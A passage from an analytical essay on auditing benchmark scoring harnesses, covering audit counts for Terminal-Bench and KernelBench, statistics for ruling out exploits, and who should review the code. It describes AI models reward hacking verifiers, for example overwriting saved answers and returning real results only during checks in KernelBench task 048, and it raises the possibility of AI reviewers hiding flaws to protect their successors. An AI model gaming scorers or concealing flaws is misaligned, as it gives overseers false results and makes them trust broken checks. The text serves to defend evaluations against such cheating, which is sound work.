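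This evidence comes from a web application, not a scoring harness, and the developers worked by hand, long before language models could help. But they had a small program to read and a clear idea of what they were looking for. Reviewers of scoring code often cover hundreds of tasks as well as the shared code, and fewer of them have training in this kind of attack. One reviewer working alone probably wouldn't do much better than those developers. A benchmark team can, however, dismiss most false reports by running the claimed exploit.

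### Four counts for Terminal-Bench 2.0

Auditing a benchmark again also indicates what the first review missed. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0 as "carefully curated", and its team had an agent look for exploits in every task before release. Later audits still found many exploits, though their counts differ.

| Audit | Tasks counted as hackable | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Wrench*, April 2026 | 14 of 89 | Three models, blind |
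| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 13 of 89 | The same three models, blind |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 47 of 89 | The same three models, blind |
| BenchJack, 2026 | Every task it ran | A coding agent that had read the harness |

The June and October counts seem to rest on the same set of runs, so the difference between them is not evidence that models became much better at cheating in those four months. All three blind audits used the same models and report 3,632 successful hacks, and the June and October papers also give the same number of passing runs.

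The 3,632 hacks in *Terminal Wrench* come from the second of two rounds of attacks. In the first, the researchers made more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks, using several versions of the instruction to cheat. A language model sorted the attempts into serious exploits, minor hacks, honest solutions and failures, which left 395 tasks with at least one hack. The researchers then attacked those tasks again, checked some of the results by hand and confirmed 331 tasks as hackable.

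Double counting explains some of the difference between the papers. The five collections contain 1,968 tasks in total, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 with the original Terminal-Bench, and another pair of collections shares 20, so only 1,860 are distinct. In June, Zhong and colleagues reported 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968. In October, Zeng and colleagues reported 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. Using the smaller total for both would raise the June figure only from 16% to 17%.

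The rest of the gap comes from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count of hackable tasks rises from 85 to 171. Both papers count 238 from SETA. A looser definition of "hackable" doesn't explain the rise. Even if the October paper included tasks that showed a hack in the first stage but dropped out in the second, at most 395 tasks would count, which is fewer than 409. And if all 3,632 hacks came from 331 tasks, they aren't enough to show that 409 tasks are hackable. The October count must use some further runs, match runs to tasks differently or contain a mistake. The October paper's description of the audit doesn't mention the earlier figure.

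The audit's count of 13 may have been too low. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made its three blind attempts on each of 77 Terminal-Bench tasks in June, the judge confirmed hacks on 36 of them. If most of those 77 belong to version 2.0, then one model with three attempts per task found far more hackable tasks than the audit did with three models and many more attempts. Until someone explains the difference, the safest reading is that blind attackers could cheat on between a seventh and a half of the tasks.

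The figure for BenchJack measures something different because its exploit used a weakness that all the tasks shared, while *Terminal Wrench* describes its exploits as specific to each task. A team could fix everything on either list and leave every problem on the other in place. A reviewer who attacks only individual tasks can miss a shared weakness and report that most tasks are sound when all of them are exploitable.

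None of these figures gives the share of exploits that the original review found. Calculating that share would require the number the team found and fixed before release, which the team does not appear to have published.

### KernelBench with and without the verifier's code

The October results for KernelBench show how much blind attacks can miss. Zeng and colleagues ran their attack-and-repair loop on 53 of its tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as both attacker and repairer. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the results, as they had on Terminal-Bench. These are the success rates per attempt for Opus 5, with its legitimate pass rate in the last column:

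| State of the harness | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Source-aware attacks | Legitimate pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 67.9% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| After separation | 3.1% | 3.8% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| After the loop | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.1% | 98.1% |

A clean container isn't enough for separation on KernelBench, because the verifier has to run the submitted code to time it. Zeng and colleagues also moved the timing into a separate program that the submission can't alter. That stopped nearly all the blind and hinted attacks, and the loop stopped the rest.

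When Opus 5 could read the verifier, it cheated at least once on 47 of the 53 tasks. A team that had tested only with blind attacks would have missed these exploits and concluded that none remained. The result also depends on the attacker. When given the code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 62.9% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44.0%, so a review with Gemini alone would have made the same harness look much safer.

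The 0% is the better guide to what Opus 5 would do in an ordinary evaluation, while the 81.1% better indicates how many flaws an agent could still exploit if it knew the code or worked out the same idea.

Even the 0% success rate does not rule out smaller cheats. Zeng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reported at least a tenfold speedup and a model judge confirmed it was a cheat. An honest submission needs only 95% of the reference program's speed to pass. A submission that faked a threefold speedup would therefore have improved its score without counting as a successful attack.

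In task 048, for example, which averages a large block of numbers along one dimension, the loop's search ended after five repairs. The attacker first overwrote the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros, and then read the saved answers. After repairs to both, it altered the reference program. Once that was impossible, it returned correct results during the verifier's checks and zeros during the timing. When the verifier began to check every timed result, the attacker computed the answer once and returned the stored copy each time, because the input never changed. The fifth repair supplied a new input for every call. The attacker then failed three times, and the loop classed the task as "robust".

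### What a series of failures can rule out

Three failures are weak evidence that no exploit exists. Suppose that an attacker has the same chance of success, *p*, on every attempt, and that one attempt doesn't affect another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would make the observed failures less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that remains plausible:

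*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

On KernelBench task 046, none of Zhong and colleagues' 49 blind attempts found the trick of slowing down the reference program. The formula gives an upper limit of about 5.9% for 49 attempts, so the true rate of finding the trick could be anywhere from zero to one attempt in 17. With three attempts, the upper limit would be 63%.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 3 attempts all fail | Chance that 49 attempts all fail |
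|---|---|---|
| 63% | 5% | Almost none |
| 30% | 34% | Almost none |
| 10% | 73% | 0.6% |
| 5.9% | 83% | 5% |
| 1% | 97% | 61% |

One of the main results in the October paper concerns 295 tasks across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA on which Opus 5 had cheated blind before the loop. Afterwards, all three of its blind attempts to cheat failed on 201 of them, or 68.1%. For any one of those 201 tasks, three failures can't rule out an exploit that works more than half the time.

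The tasks as a group give better evidence than any single task. If all 201 had an exploit that worked 63% of the time, all three attempts would have failed on only about one in 20. The other results also suggest that three attempts catch most of the easy exploits. The published rates imply that Opus 5 could still cheat blind on 96 tasks after the loop, succeeding in about 200 of its 288 attempts on them. If every remaining exploit were that easy, three attempts would have missed only about four hackable tasks.

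A few attempts can easily miss the harder exploits. If 100 tasks each had an exploit that works one time in ten, about 73 would look clean after three attempts. The October paper may contain a small example of this. After the repairs, Opus 5 could still cheat on 96 tasks. At most 94 of them can be among the 295 it had cheated on originally, because the other 201 showed no successful attack against the repaired verifiers. On the remaining two, Opus 5 must have failed three times against the original verifier and then succeeded against the repaired one. Either the repairs opened a new loophole on those tasks or the original three attempts had missed one.

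More attempts help, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate to be ruled out falls. With 95% confidence, ruling out a rate above 10% takes 29 failures in a row on each task, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. For 201 tasks, the 1% threshold would require about 60,000 attempts. An evaluation that runs each task a few times may not need such certainty, but training does, because a model may attempt the same task thousands of times. An exploit that works once in 100 attempts would succeed about ten times in 1,000 attempts, and each success would reinforce it.

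The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but 49 attempts by one model with one prompt are less independent than attempts by 49 different people, because the model may keep returning to the same few ideas. The limit of 5.9% therefore applies only to that model and prompt. A stronger model may do far better, as Opus 4.7 did on the KernelBench verifier that the June loop had wrongly classified as robust.

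Some attempts to find exploits end in an honest solution, which doesn't show whether a cheat would have worked. In the second stage of *Terminal Wrench*, Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of the attempts in which it was told to cheat, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If two of an attacker's three attempts end that way and the third fails to cheat, the designer can rule out only success rates above 95%.

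### Estimating the total from what two reviewers share

If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their findings can indicate how many exploits both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose one reviewer, Ana, finds 12 exploits, and another, Ben, finds 10, and six of them are the same. Ben found six of Ana's 12, so he seems to find about half of what exists. If so, his 10 exploits are half of the total, which must be about 20:

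12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers have found 16 different exploits, so about four remain. The calculation takes no extra review work if two people are reviewing anyway, but it requires that they not compare notes before they finish.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. It would be 24 if Ana and Ben had five findings in common, and 17 if they had seven in common. It also depends on when two findings count as the same exploit, a question that duplicate reports raise in a bounty.

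Shared blind spots cause a more serious error. The method assumes that Ben is as likely to find an exploit that Ana missed as one that she found. Suppose both read the verifier's code but neither thinks to examine the tools it calls, which allow 15 more exploits. Ana and Ben would still find 12 and 10, with six in common, so the method would still estimate 20 exploits when the real total was 35.

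The estimate can be too low even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some exploits are easier to find than others. Suppose a harness has 10 obvious exploits, each of which any reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 30 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Two reviewers would each find about 11 exploits and share about seven of them, mostly the obvious ones. The formula would put the total at about 18 instead of 40. Reviewers who keep finding the same exploits may therefore think they have nearly finished when most of the obscure ones remain.

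BenchGuard's results suggest that models tend to miss the same issues. Each of its five models missed between 11 and 16 of the 24 BIXBench issues. If their misses were independent, multiplying the miss rates would give a 5% chance of all five missing any given issue. We would then expect about one of the 24 issues to escape all five models, but four did. According to Tu and colleagues, the issues that the models only partly identified mostly involved conventions of the field, which comparing the task's files doesn't reveal. Adding a similar sixth model would probably help little with those issues.

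Auto Benchmark Audit compares two modes, one that reads only the task's files and one that also has transcripts. On average, the files-only mode flagged 53% of the major issues that the transcript mode reported, with a range of 29% to 63% across benchmarks. By the reasoning used for Ana and Ben, reading the files alone finds roughly half of the major issues. That is probably an overestimate, since both modes used the same model and much of the same material. False alarms in the transcript mode would bias the estimate downward, but people who checked 25 of that mode's findings on SWE-bench Verified fully agreed with 92% of them.

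Reviewers who work in different ways share fewer blind spots. Rajan's script for corrupting correct answers, for example, exposed weak verifiers that his attackers had missed. But different methods are good at finding different exploits, so the findings overlap less and the estimate can be too high. If Ana only reads code and Ben only attacks without it, they might share two findings instead of six, and the formula would give 60. The designer should treat the result as a minimum when the reviewers think alike. When their methods differ a lot, the formula is of little use, but the longer combined list of exploits is more useful than an estimate.

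## Who should carry out the review?

Reviewers who think alike tend to miss the same exploits, so the choice of reviewers matters as well as the amount of review. The candidates are the benchmark's authors, the laboratory whose model the benchmark will score, outside evaluators, competing laboratories and AI models.

Bias does less harm here than in most kinds of auditing, because others can run the script a reviewer provides as evidence of an exploit. Someone still has to judge whether the script cheats, but exaggerated claims are hard to sustain. The harm comes from exploits that a biased reviewer doesn't look for or doesn't report.

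| Reviewer | Knowledge | Independence | Cost | Reason to miss or omit a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's authors | What each task should measure | None | Low, as they know the code | Each flaw delays the release or costs them a task |
| Laboratory being scored | What its models try during training | None | High in staff time, but affordable | A loophole may raise its score |
| Outside evaluator | How other people run the same tests | Good for public code, weaker where a laboratory grants access | High, and someone has to pay | May want to keep its access |
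| Competing laboratory | Similar to the scored laboratory's | Partial | High | Its own model may use the same loophole |
| AI model | Reads code and runs attacks quickly, with uneven judgement | Depends on who trained it and what the harness will score | A dollar or two per task | Shares blind spots with the tested agent, and may not be honest |

### Reviewers with a stake in the score

Sometimes only a person who knows what a task is for can tell a cheat from a solution. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five SWE-bench Verified tasks in ways that would probably not work in the real project. On one, it disabled a failing check without fixing the cause. But removing a check is occasionally the right fix, and someone unfamiliar with the code may not know when. Task authors can also fix the flaws they find, which other reviewers can only report.

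But authors tend to overlook flaws in their own tasks, and they may have little reason to look hard for them. Bercovich writes that the growing market for evaluation environments pressures people to ship tasks quickly, often without a thorough adversarial review of the verifier. The customer who trains a model on a weak task suffers most of the damage, and the seller may never hear about it.

The laboratory whose model is being scored has evidence that nobody else has, because it can see what the model does over thousands of attempts in training. It also has a strong reason to fix its training tasks. Zeng and colleagues, citing a post by Anthropic, say that environments open to reward hacking contribute disproportionately to misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

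For published benchmarks, the incentive is weaker and lopsided. A laboratory's score falls when a test rejects correct work and rises when a test accepts bad work, so the laboratory gains more from finding false rejects. OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that its own model kept failing. OpenAI had an innocent reason for this, and its later audit of SWE-bench Pro did report lenient tests. Still, even if a reviewer reports every finding, the choice of what to examine can favour the reviewer's interests.

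A competing laboratory would gain from exposing loopholes that inflate a rival's score, and it has the staff and models to find them. As a partial precedent, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, though not each other's scoring code, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic argued that no single team can explore every useful idea for such tests.

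Laboratories report results on the same public benchmarks, so a loophole that helps one may help them all and give each a reason to stay silent about it. A laboratory would also be reluctant to show a rival its private training tasks, because they reveal what it wants its next model to do.

### Outsiders and their access

An evaluator that doesn't sell models gains nothing from a high score. It may also notice differences that insiders take for granted. CAISI allowed internet access when it ran SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark's documentation didn't state a clear preference. CAISI had to read transcripts posted by other evaluators to learn that they ran the benchmark without internet access.

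Outsiders can attack a public benchmark without permission, but they need the laboratory's cooperation to review a private harness. METR similarly depended on Anthropic when it reviewed part of the company's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but the next one would still depend on the company's goodwill.

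Money raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. An evaluator who takes no payment from the laboratories avoids this problem but needs donors.

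### Does a model find what the tested agent would find?

Zhong and colleagues argue that an AI model can work well as a reviewer of code that will score other AI models. The review only has to stop the exploits that the tested agents would find. Models of the same generation tend to think of the same exploits because they have similar abilities and learn from similar data. If the reviewing model misses an exploit, the tested agent will probably miss it too. They consider the review loop well suited to reinforcement learning, where the attacker can be the same class of model as the one in training.

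Their KernelBench results partly support this. When Gemini 3 Flash attacked blind and the loop ended early, the repairs did nothing to stop Opus 4.7, but blind cheating by the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% of attempts to 20%. The loop seems to have closed the exploits that Gemini models find but not the ones Opus finds. Each rate comes from 49 attempts on a single task, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

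In the October experiment, models from different companies also differed in how many tasks they cheated on. On the 102 original Terminal-Bench tasks, with three blind attempts at each, Opus 5 cheated on 89, GPT-5.6 Sol on 70 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 38. A review by Sol would therefore have cleared at least 19 tasks on which Opus 5 could cheat. Some of the gap may come from Sol solving tasks honestly when told to cheat. After a weaker model that could read the code had attacked and repaired the harnesses, the counts fell to 18, 13 and 13. Reading the code apparently helped the weaker model find exploits that other companies' models would have used and that it might have missed blind.

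Even if the reviewer is the same model as the tested agent, it would need to make as many attempts as the agent does to find the same exploits. In three attempts, it will probably miss a rare exploit that the agent would find repeatedly during training.

The argument also applies only to the current generation of models. An exploit that neither the reviewer nor the agent can find does no harm until a later model finds it, and by then people may have relied on the harness for a year. Zhong and colleagues accept that the loop can defend only against exploits its attacker finds, and they recommend updating the attacker periodically. This works only if the maintainers update it before each new model's scores appear.

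### Would a model report a flaw in its own scoring code?

A model's review can be poor even when the model is honest. Wijk and colleagues had so much material about the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they judged the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. People can catch a wrong claim about an exploit by running the exploit, but that won't show them which details the review left out.

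Dishonesty would be harder to detect, because a model that hides an exploit and a model that never thought of it leave the same record. The attack-and-repair loop is particularly vulnerable, since a model protecting a loophole would only have to fail three times. The repairing model could also leave a gap on purpose, in code that people may never read.

A model reviewing the harness might have a motive to keep quiet about flaws if the harness will score it or train its successor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Keeping quiet about a flaw in a successor's training task could be one way to do so. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour,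 and that reinforcement learning can make them increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions. Neither finding shows a model concealing a flaw in scoring code, but the second suggests that a reviewing model may pay close attention to what the review rewards. Rewarding each confirmed exploit should therefore bring more reports than rewarding a conclusion that the code has no flaws.

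The October experiment shows why self-assessment is a problem even when the reviewer has no motive to be biased. GPT-5.6 Sol judged both its own attacks and those of Opus 5, and its own had the lower confirmed success rate against the final Terminal-Bench verifiers. Sol may have attacked less well, or it may have judged its own work more leniently, and the two rates are not enough to tell which.

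Researchers could test a model's honesty directly by planting flaws in a harness and having the model review it several times, sometimes telling it that the harness will score its successor and sometimes that it will score an unrelated program. If the model reports fewer flaws when it expects the harness to score its successor, it is probably holding some back. The researchers would also have to hide that this was a test, since a model's awareness of being tested can change the result.

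Until someone can show that a model reports honestly, the people running the review can make it riskier for the model to hide flaws. They can plant a few flaws in every harness and distrust any review that doesn't mention them. They can also use models from several companies, which have less reason to protect one another's successors. Or they can give the code to a weaker, older model, which is less able to deceive and won't be tested in the coming evaluation. However, a weaker model misses more flaws, and a stronger attacker may still get through, as Opus 5 did on Terminal-Bench.

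### Answers supplied by the developer

A reviewer of the harness cannot stop a developer from building the answers into the agent. Zhong and colleagues call this a problem of mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people with their own interests behave as the organiser wants. A developer who controls the run can also get around any protection in the code.

Terminal-Bench introduced rules for submissions to its leaderboard in April 2026 after several incidents.

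| Agent | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OB-1 | The developer changed the time limits | It said it hadn't known this was cheating, and resubmitted |
| OB-1, again | The agent's program contained encrypted solutions | Removal from the leaderboard and a public apology |
| Pilot | The developer uploaded each task's tests with the agent | Removal, with an invitation to resubmit after the developer called it an accident |
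| ForgeCode | The agent fetched solutions from the internet and put them in its own instructions file | A score of zero for those runs |

Terminal-Bench requires developers to supply a transcript of every passing run, and a model judge reads them all. A run that contains a reward hack scores zero, though the developer can challenge the verdict. If the developer altered the benchmark to help its agent, or gave the agent information about particular tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission and decides case by case whether the organisation may submit again. Automatic checks look for changed settings, and Terminal-Bench relies on its users to spot other violations.

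The ForgeCode case shows how hard it can be to separate a model's reward hack from the effect of a developer's design. Fetching a solution is a reward hack when a model decides to do it, but here it happened while the agent was building the instructions file it reads at the start of every task, a step the developer designs. The case received the penalty for a reward hack.

The transcripts are most useful for catching careless cheating. An agent with stored answers may write the right solution without investigating anything, which is the sign that Bercovich looks for in task authors' reference solutions. A determined developer could make the agent appear to investigate first, or edit the transcript, because the run happens on the developer's own machines. Terminal-Bench's plan to publish the judge would let developers check their submissions before uploading them, but dishonest developers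 could also use it to test whether their cheating would be caught. It would be safer for the organisers to run each agent themselves on tasks the developer has never seen, though they would have to pay for the runs and keep those tasks secret.

Harness design can at least reduce a developer's temptation to extend time limits. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that don't affect the final results. A developer gains less from extending a time limit that rarely matters.

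### Who does this work now

Terminal-Bench's maintainers appear to attack their own verifiers routinely. Zeng and colleagues write that the benchmark's official repository has adopted an earlier version of their loop to audit tasks for exploits. They are describing their own tool, and one of them, Bercovich, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench.

CAISI tests models and tries to improve how others test them. It says scoring functions must resist gaming by the models they score, but its method starts with finished runs. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, several model reviewers search the transcripts, people check what they flag, and CAISI then changes the harness or the rules. It now runs coding evaluations offline and limits agents in cybersecurity evaluations to installing software and visiting approved sites. Its CVE-Bench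 instructions now warn that an agent fails if, like GPT-4o, it crashes the server without using the intended vulnerability.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes a similar approach. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the institute worked with a company called Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this purpose, and with CAISI and other evaluators to write a paper on reviewing transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the institute as increasingly adding such analysis to its pass rates. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge support from the institute and NIST, so both governments have also funded more direct attacks.

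METR looks for loopholes in its own tasks, and in October it gained access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Scoring code isn't among these exclusions, so METR could presumably examine the harnesses that Anthropic uses in training if it chose to.

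Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines their tasks. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could work covertly against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. None of the four is assigned to attack scoring code, though OpenAI says assessors may see source code and evaluation data when their work requires it.

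Transluce comes closest to carrying out this kind of review. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of selected tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will also have many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. A reviewer with that material could find a faulty scorer, but the announcement doesn't mention scoring code, and six weeks is short.

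Critics think OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. These limits would matter in a harness review, because an engineer who already knows about a loophole can quickly point it out.

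### Publishing an exploit or reporting it privately

A public report helps everyone who runs a benchmark, and public transcripts help further. SWE-bench hosts the logs of leaderboard submissions, so after users reported the loophole in the project histories, others could check how far it had affected the results.

The drawback is that agents and their developers can read the report too. Zhong and colleagues released thousands of successful hacks and considered the risk low because they had used only public models, which attackers could already use themselves. This is a good argument for releasing exploits that models found, since anyone with the same model can probably find them again. It is weaker for the eight exploits that people devised for Harbor, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed only a hint to carry them out.

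Publishing an exploit is less dangerous after the harness has been repaired. When Zeng and colleagues moved grading into a separate container, attackers who knew a published exploit did worse than attackers with no hint. Sol's success rate was 3.9% with hints and 19.9% without, and Gemini's was 3.3% with hints and 19.9% without. It therefore makes sense to publish exploits found by public models immediately, and to hold back those that needed human ingenuity until the maintainers have had a fixed period to repair the harness. Other benchmarks may share the weakness, so the reviewer should warn their maintainers during the same period.

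For a private harness, the laboratory controls much of what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But describing an exploit doesn't require revealing much secret material. Without printing any code, a reviewer can usually state what the harness wrongly trusted, how many scores the flaw affected and whether the laboratory has fixed it.

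### Dividing the work

Before release, a benchmark's authors should run the attacks that cost little in model fees, because they can fix any flaws they find. They should give the attacker the verifier's code and use models from more than one company. They should also state what agents may do, including whether they have internet access, so that later reviewers don't have to guess what counts as cheating.

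Someone who didn't build the harness should then attack the code that all the tasks share, because a single flaw there does the most damage. This is probably the best use of scarce outside experts. They can also plant flaws to test whether the model reviewers find them. Whoever decides whether a disputed pass is a cheat should know the subject and have no part in attacking or repairing the code.

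Leaderboard organisers have to police submissions, since only they see every developer's entry. The laboratory should repeat the attack on the scoring code with each new model before reporting its score, because at that point the laboratory may be the only one with access to the model.
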